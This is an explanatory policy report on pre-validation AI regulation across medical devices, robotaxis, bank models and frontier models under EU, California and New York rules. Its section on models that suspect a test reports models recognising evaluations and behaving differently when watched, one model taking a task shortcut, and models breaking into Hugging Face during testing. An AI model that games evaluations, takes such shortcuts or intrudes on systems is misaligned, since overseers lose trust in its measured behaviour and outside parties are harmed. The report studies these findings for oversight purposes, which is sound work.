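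| Clinical validation reported | Average recalls per recalled device |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.4 |
| On past data | 1.9 |
| In a prospective trial | 2.0 |

After adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. These companies made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch faster may be a reason, though large companies might also have more customers to report faults and more staff to handle a recall.

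The study can't show that missing validation caused the recalls. It relied on public summaries, so some devices in the "none" group may have had unpublished tests. It also excluded faults that manufacturers fixed with software updates they didn't call recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar but less certain pattern among 903 devices followed up to August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But software sold as part of a physical machine was also recalled far more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%). After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that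 a typical device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a clinical performance study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlapped almost entirely.

The raw threefold difference therefore probably overstates how much a clinical study reduces recalls. Recalls are also a crude measure of harm. If Pellworth's software missed one collapsed lung in four at a hospital that never checked for misses, there would be no recall.

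### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits autonomous vehicles in stages. A company may first test them with a safety driver who can take control, then without one, and finally deploy them commercially. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 require at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles such as trucks, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

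The minimum mileage proves very little about safety. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident only that it crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles (the distance divided by three). American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. They kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, and a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its car was at least that safe.

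The company must therefore also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim such as "this car can drive without a person at up to 35 miles an hour, in dry weather, in this district". The company divides this claim into smaller ones, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely if a sensor fails. Each smaller claim needs evidence from simulations, a test track or the road. A reviewer can challenge the evidence for one claim, or look for a danger that the company left out.

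A crash in San Francisco shows how serious an omission can be. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible but is dangerous when somebody is under the car.

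On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, but Cruise disputed this account. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect it went back to the first stage. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV to get the permits back.

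Two months before the crash, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed. The 2026 rules let the DMV impose such a limit itself. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather. This is an improvement, because a regulator that can only suspend a company or leave it alone tends to wait too long to act.

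### The United Nations rules on automated driving

Safety cases are now part of international vehicle rules as well. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Neither changes American law by itself.

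Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, according to UN News (2026). The proposed Global Technical Regulation also requires a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). In March, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

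A fixed test would be easier to apply, but a manufacturer could design a car to pass it, and a list of tests would probably not include a pedestrian whom another car has just thrown into the road. However, two authorities can read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, and the manufacturer knows far more about the car than either authority does. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as the "definitive validation of this technology".

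### Bank models before and after April 2026

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and detect fraud. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance on managing these models, and they replaced it on 17 April 2026. The older guidance, in the version the FDIC (2024) adopted, is stricter about models with known faults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives banks more discretion.

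| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, the bank should document this, tell users and managers, and add compensating controls | Validation generally comes first, but an urgent business need, for example, may justify earlier use with limits or closer monitoring |
| Serious faults | No use, or use only under very tight constraints, until the bank resolves them | The bank considers adjusting or redeveloping the model |
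| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Objective experts with enough independence; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |

Suppose a bank has a new model for lending to small bakeries. It can't compare the model's predictions with actual defaults, because it has never lent to bakeries and most defaults take a year or two to appear. Under either version of the guidance, the bank could limit itself at first to 400 loans of $50,000 each, have a loan officer review each one, and stop if too many borrowers fall behind. Its exposure would be capped at $20 million. If a quarter of the borrowers defaulted and the bank recovered only 40% of what they owed, it would lose $3 million. The bank could therefore estimate its potential losses before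 it knew how accurate the model was.

The bank might also raise the model's estimates of default to be cautious. The FDIC's text warns that such adjustments may not be as conservative as they seem. For example, if the model ranks bakeries in the wrong order, doubling every estimate doesn't correct the order.

The 2026 guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The three agencies excluded generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because both were "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for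 information about how banks use these systems.

By June, before the answers were in, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence". The term comes from a recent presidential order and also covers ordinary AI, but the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests that examiners look at what a bank allows a system to do, whether a person approves its actions or only watches them, and how the bank would suspend the system if it failed.

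The OCC recommends judging risk by the consequences of failure, whatever the technology. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach is more sensible than the April guidance, whose definition of a model excludes simple rule-based software.

The OCC's framework creates no expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. A bank therefore has clearer guidance on validating a traditional credit score than on validating a chatbot that discusses loans with customers. The chatbot is probably harder to validate, and lending laws apply to both.

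### Limiting harm without knowing the error rate

The conditions in these sectors resemble each other because they solve the same problem. For a tool like Larkfield's, a rough estimate of the harm is:

people harmed = people exposed × share misjudged × share of errors that nobody catches

Validation estimates how often a system makes errors. Before that estimate exists, a regulator can still limit how many people the system affects and how many of its errors go uncaught. Suppose a hiring tool misjudges 20% of applicants. In a trial with 600 applicants and recruiters who catch 90% of its errors, about 12 people would be harmed. If customers used the same tool on 20,000 applicants and caught only 30% of its errors, 2,800 would be harmed. Limits on time, place, fleet size or total lending reduce the number of people exposed, and a safety driver or loan officer catches some of the errors.

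The human fallback is usually the weakest of these conditions. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that is nearly always right, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the fallback works. Larkfield, for example, could plant errors to test whether its recruiters catch them.

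Monitoring helps only if someone decides beforehand what result would end the trial. Pellworth's limits serve this purpose for each update, and the bakery lender needs a similar limit for late payments. Without one, a company that has already spent a year on a trial will find reasons to continue.

The sectors differ more on disclosure and consent. Patients in a device study and applicants in a real-world test can refuse to take part. A borrower may never learn that the bank's model is new, and a pedestrian in San Francisco can't opt out of sharing the road with a robotaxi. Road tests would be impossible if every passer-by had to consent, so protecting pedestrians depends more on the permit.

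### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear.

| Exception | Who must produce evidence | Who judges it | If the evidence is too weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-world test under the AI Act | Provider | Market surveillance authority | No test, unless the authority stays silent for 30 days |
| Investigational device | Manufacturer | Review board, and the FDA for significant risks | No study |
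| Planned update to a device | Manufacturer | FDA for the plan, manufacturer for each update | The old version stays in use |
| Driverless car in California | Manufacturer | DMV | The safety driver stays in the car |
| Bank model | The bank's own staff | The bank's managers, and perhaps an examiner later | The bank may use the model with limits |

Banks have the most freedom before validation. This is partly justified because a bank loses its own money when it lends to a business that can't repay. The argument is weaker when a model wrongly refuses a loan. The bank loses a little profit, but the business may close, and the bank never finds out that the model was wrong because there are no repayments to compare with the prediction.

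After full release, the burden of proof often shifts to the regulator. The FDA can require further studies of some devices, but a 510(k) clearance has no expiry date, so a manufacturer with weak evidence can normally keep selling until someone finds a fault. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances that would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied confirming data. This would keep the burden on the manufacturer, which is best placed to collect the data. But a hospital could lose a useful device because a small company couldn't afford the study, so the FDA would probably have to reserve such clearances for devices whose errors could cause serious harm.

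## What is expected of frontier models that no accepted test can validate

Pellworth can design a convincing study of its X-ray software because doctors agree on what the software is for and can check whether a lung has collapsed. No equivalent study exists for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Developers can measure many things about these models, but no set of results is generally accepted as proof that one is safe to release. Laws in Europe and the United States therefore mostly require developers to write down how they will decide whether to release a model, and then to follow that process.

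### Why validation is harder

Larkfield could sample past nursing applications, but a frontier model has no single purpose. People use the same model to write wedding speeches, find flaws in banking software and ask about viruses. Testers therefore have no agreed list of uses to sample, and users invent new ones after release.

The worst harms are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in one conversation per million. A test of 100,000 random conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.90), but a chatbot that has a billion conversations a month will give such help about 1,000 times a month. Testers can search for dangerous responses instead of sampling at random, but then the result depends on how inventive they are. They also can't measure the outcome directly, because that would mean helping somebody make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as laboratory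 work on a harmless microbe.

Testing a model can itself cause harm. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during safety testing. Some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release. A year-long trial of the kind used for medical devices would be more thorough, but most customers would have moved on to a newer model by the time it ended.

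### Models that suspect a test

Unlike X-ray software, frontier models can increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release and published some of its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar findings for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

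The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for changed the results significantly, but telling it only that it was in a test did not. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

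A smaller experiment points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one artificial task, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

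OpenAI's models behaved worse in tests, while Fable 5.2 behaved better when told about one, so developers can't assume which way the error runs and adjust the score to match. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to report full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were variations on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, and the model's output often identified them as tests. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when its output didn't mention it. The company was honest about not trusting the results to represent real behaviour, but its decision left outsiders with no figure.

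### 194,955 benchmark questions

Developers publish many of their results as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the questions in well-known benchmarks are about the risks the EU wants developers to assess.

The researchers chose five benchmarks after reading public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which ones the companies used. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, because it was newer and experts had written it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. Experts labelled 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Of three AI models tested on reproducing these labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest.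 Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It then labelled all 194,955 questions, and the researchers assigned the labels to the four risks that the code names.

| Risk named by the EU | Labels | Reported coverage | Main source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 104,640 for making things up, 56,249 for bias |
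| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 1,857 for using capabilities harmfully; only 17 for knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 1,353 for lawlessness; only 31 for hacking ability |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 813 for conflict with human values |

No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

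The 88.2% should not reassure anyone. It divides the number of labels by the number of questions, although one question can have several labels. Most of the labels for making things up come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, because the study counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a fabrication. A model that misremembers the date of a battle has not manipulated anyone. (MMLU's total of 115,700 also appears to include about 100,000 training questions, which developers don't use when they report a score.)

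The other coverage figures are probably too high. According to Prandi and colleagues, the 813 questions about human values mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Without them, only 31 labels remain for loss of control, or about one for every 6,300 questions. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of harmful use. These labels account for more than half of the reported coverage of weapons, but most are probably mistakes because the exam consists largely of very hard academic questions.

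The check against experts doesn't help much with the rarest subjects. If only 17 questions in the collection concern dangerous weapons, a sample of 597 would contain 0.05 on average. The researchers argue that gaps this large would remain even with a reasonable number of labelling errors. This is plausible because exam questions are a poor way to find out whether a model would evade oversight.

The study covers only six benchmarks and leaves out more specialised tests. Its survey of company documents lists biology tests from SecureBio for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of these are among the study's 194,955 questions. It also leaves out the confidential work of evaluators such as METR. Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential tests are no substitute for a public standard. Their results show that good scores on famous benchmarks are no evidence that a developer has assessed the risks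 the EU considers most serious, though developers may have assessed them in other ways.

### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for the possibility of severe, large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers are expected to set and defend their own pass marks, since the chapter doesn't contain one.

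Corvane, a fictional developer, is about to release a large model and has signed the code. It first writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. It must consider the four risks in the table above and look for others specific to its model.

Corvane then defines tiers for each risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Measure 4.1, which requires tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise a company whose model had passed every threshold would have none left to watch for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, and conditions for halting development in eight.

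Corvane's top tier for biology begins when novices with the model's help complete 50% of the steps in a harmless laboratory exercise. In Corvane's tests, they complete 38%. The code requires a safety margin, so a score below 50% isn't enough by itself to place the model below the top tier. The margin has to allow for testers who failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, improvements made after the test, and safeguards that users might get around.

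Corvane allows 6 points for weak testing and 5 for better tools that might appear after release. The total is 38 + 6 + 5 = 49%, just below the top tier. After its last three releases, outsiders got 4, 5 and 9 points more out of its models than its own testers had, and the 6 is the average of these. If Corvane used the worst case of 9 instead, the total would be 52%, and it would need the top tier's safeguards before release. Both choices are defensible, so a reviewer should ask whether Corvane chose the average before or after it saw the 38%.

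Corvane may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable under its own criteria. Corvane must normally send the AI Office a model report with its test results, safeguards and reasons for proceeding by the time the model goes on the market. It must also use qualified, independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or Corvane searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must count the lack of outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. The shortage of testing time that Axios describes makes this exception more important than it looks.

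Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study from October 2026, lists four responsibilities, which Corvane might assign as follows:

| Responsibility | At Corvane |
| --- | --- |
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | The head of research, who decides how to train and test the model |
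| Support and monitoring | A risk team that advises the head of research and challenges the tests |
| Risk assurance | Internal auditors who report to the board |

The framework has to describe this allocation. The people concerned must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company has to promote a healthy attitude to risk. Computing power may be the most useful of these resources, because a risk team that has to ask the research team for it will run fewer tests in the month before a release, when everybody else wants it too.

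### Whether signing the code proves compliance

Only harmonised standards give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, as the European Parliament's research service states. Some guides to the Act incorrectly state that a company also gains one by signing the code. Article 55 lets a provider rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but it attaches the presumption only to the standard. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

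The two are easy to confuse because they have similar effects in ordinary cases. Corvane can point to the code when the AI Office asks how it complies, and the Commission will mostly check whether Corvane did what it promised. A developer that hasn't signed has to show it complies by some other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

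In a dispute, Corvane lacks the advantage that Larkfield gets from following EN 18286, even if Corvane has followed every measure in the code. Signing the code alone helps even less, since it shows only that a company has made promises. No developer of a frontier model can get the presumption of conformity, because general-purpose models have no harmonised standards yet.

### California and New York

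The main American laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislators revised their act to follow California's closely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a growing consensus around published safety frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation. It also finds that EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any state law.

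| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Binding | Binding from 2027 |
| Safety framework | The developer follows it and gives it to the AI Office | The developer publishes and follows it | The developer publishes and follows it |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer says whether it used any | Optional, but the developer says whether it used any |
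| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The duties to implement and comply matter most because they make it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework, even if the framework goes further than the legislature would have. Previously, a company that did so risked embarrassment. Each promise now creates legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to change the researchers' "will" to "may".

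Companies can also decide which document a promise goes in. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 under both its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's SB 53. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document is easier to drop, because the law requires a company that changes its legal framework to publish the new version and explain any material change within 30 days.

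Both laws let the developer choose which standards to follow. Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Corvane could write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 for management and explain that no standard yet covers its biology tests. This would not give it a presumption of compliance. But the law requires Corvane to comply with its own framework, so if it later stopped following ISO/IEC 42001, it could breach California law even though it never had a legal duty to adopt the standard.

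Mandatory outside evaluation has been much more controversial. CSIS reports that legislators included it in earlier versions of both laws but later removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature approved in 2026, does require it. The newer bills omit the older idea of a legal duty to be able to shut a model down completely.

### The proposal for approval before release

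None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. According to CSIS, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in spring 2026 that the administration was studying a process that would let models be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the federal government early access to their models.

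Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, still a proposal as of 4 December 2026, would go much further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would not override stronger state laws.

SB 53 and the MONITOR Act differ most when the evidence is weak. Under SB 53, Corvane can publish a report that admits serious uncertainty and release the model the same day, while under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. The FDA treats new devices the same way, and requiring approval first is the more sensible default for harms that nobody can undo.

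Requiring a licence wouldn't create a valid test, however, and the new regulator would have the same incomplete evidence as the developer. It would probably have to rely on something like the safety cases that California demands for driverless cars. It would need staff who could tell a good argument from a bad one, but such people are scarce and mostly work for the companies. Without them, the regulator might approve or refuse nearly everything. An official approval based on poor evidence could be worse than none, because customers would trust it.

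### Anthropic's own gates

Until such a law exists, each developer decides when to hold a model back. Anthropic made several such decisions in November 2026.

| Gate | Decision | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration of AI research | Threshold met | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |
| Start of the next large training run | Delayed by at least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment first |
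| General release of new frontier models | Paused | Filters against misuse need to improve |
| Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | A 14-day wait | An experiment |

The first gate is the threshold that METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed by July. It is met if the acceleration is observed or expected. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

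Acting on an expectation is reasonable for this kind of risk, because measuring how fast research is going takes months of data, and by then the models responsible may be two versions old. But outsiders can't check an expectation. The wording also let Anthropic accept the threshold without conceding METR's point about what had already happened. However, the company made the statement in a filing to investors, and American law penalises false statements in such filings, so it had a stronger reason to be accurate than in a blog post.

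Anthropic's chief executive announced the other three decisions on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It followed a September essay that had called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage on the six-week training delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

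In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Using its model, the group estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay may still cost Anthropic much of its lead, while competitors and Anthropic's own smaller experiments keep the field as a whole moving at nearly the same speed. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, with an international agreement that includes China.

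The pause on general release builds on an arrangement from June, when Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for everyone, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. This arrangement limits the number of people exposed to an uncertain risk, as a cap on a robotaxi fleet does. It also depends heavily on the public version's safeguards, so it makes sense to stop adding users when the company doubts them. But a pause "until the filters improve" is only as strict as the test that ends it. To make that test checkable, Anthropic would have to set the required block rate in advance and let somebody else measure it.

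Developers also justify releasing a model by comparing it with others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model did not advance the frontier set by the company's more capable models. This is a fair argument for a weaker model, and it saves a lot of testing. But if the stronger model's safety was uncertain, the weaker one inherits some of that uncertainty, as can happen with American medical devices.

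### Who should set the exam

The best argument for self-written thresholds is that nobody yet knows which thresholds are right. If legislators had fixed a test in 2024, they might well have picked a well-known benchmark, and Prandi and colleagues show that it would have measured little. A developer can adjust in weeks. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after several incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. Legislators could not have amended a statute so quickly, and a company that faced a legal penalty for a higher rating might not have raised it at all.

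In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which quotes him, criticizes the company for replacing a rule that could stop a release with goals that it grades itself. Kaplan's logic is sound for a single company, since its rivals would carry on without it. But it also means that companies are most likely to abandon a voluntary threshold when competition is fiercest, which may be when the risk is highest.

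Outsiders also depend on the company for evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results relied on internal test methods or on configurations that the public can't use. It added that this was common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on some points. Government access is also at the company's discretion. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its September release. AISI did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and the 96% figure comes from testing that version.

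Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself proposed mandatory tests of the most serious risks in June. His November principles for legislation include audits and outside evaluators with the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that would also slow its competitors, but such rules are still the obvious remedy for the problem Kaplan described.

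For now, developers probably have to write most of the tests, because they know their models best and the methods change every few months. There is much less reason to let them grade the results alone, or to change a threshold once a model gets close to it. Larkfield's auditors would want to see a dated record showing that the limit was set before the test. A regulator could apply the same principle to Corvane by letting it relax a threshold only for models it has not started training.

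## What happens when a regulator finds a gap

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. National authorities can enforce the high-risk rules against companies such as Larkfield once those rules begin in December 2027. The two kinds of regulator follow different procedures, and so far only the AI Office has a case that shows how its procedure works.

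### National authorities and AI systems

Suppose that in 2028 several nurses complain that Larkfield's tool ranks people with career gaps too low. Under *Article 79* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the national market surveillance authority must evaluate the tool if it has sufficient reason to think the tool threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements, including any the nurses didn't mention.

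If the tool fails, the authority must require Larkfield to correct it, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also removes the tool from hospitals that already use it. The authority sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

Three weeks is very little time to fix a model, and Larkfield's gap assessment allowed ten weeks for validation on nursing applications alone. The company would probably have to withdraw the nursing version and bring it back later. It would also have to act on every copy it had sold in the EU.

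If Larkfield does too little, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the tool in its own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable measures too.

Under Article 82, an authority can order a provider to remove a risk even if the system complies with the Act and the provider's records are perfect.

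Fines come on top of these measures. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the maximum amounts.

| Breach | Who imposes the fine | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practice | Usually a national authority | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Other duties for AI systems | Usually a national authority | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to an authority or notified body | Usually a national authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
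| Duties for general-purpose models | Commission | €15 million or 3% |

The limit is normally the higher figure in each row, but for small companies it is the lower one under Article 99. If Larkfield has a turnover of €5 million, the most it could pay for breaking a high-risk duty is €150,000. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and must consider the economic viability of small firms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

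National authorities usually supervise AI systems, but the AI Office supervises some. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these include systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Larkfield's tool runs on another company's model, so a national authority is responsible for it. If that company sold its own CV tool built on that model, the AI Office would supervise it.

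Many national authorities may not be ready. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The AI Office can discuss a problem with a developer before it uses any formal power. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". If they don't resolve the problem, the Act provides the powers below.

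| Power | What it allows | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The answers are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
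| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to its API or even its source code under *Article 92*. It can therefore repeat a developer's tests rather than rely on the reported score.

The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in this order. Under Article 101, it can fine Corvane, the fictional developer from the previous section, for a misleading answer to its first request, even if there turns out to be nothing wrong with Corvane's model. If Corvane offers during a dialogue to add safeguards, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the case without a fine.

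Article 93 is oddly drafted. It lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative, but not with Article 55, which covers systemic risk. If Corvane's work on systemic risk is poor, the Commission can request new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 doesn't set this condition for withdrawing the model, though a court would probably still expect strong evidence for the harsher measure.

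Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may already have copies, and nobody can recall those.

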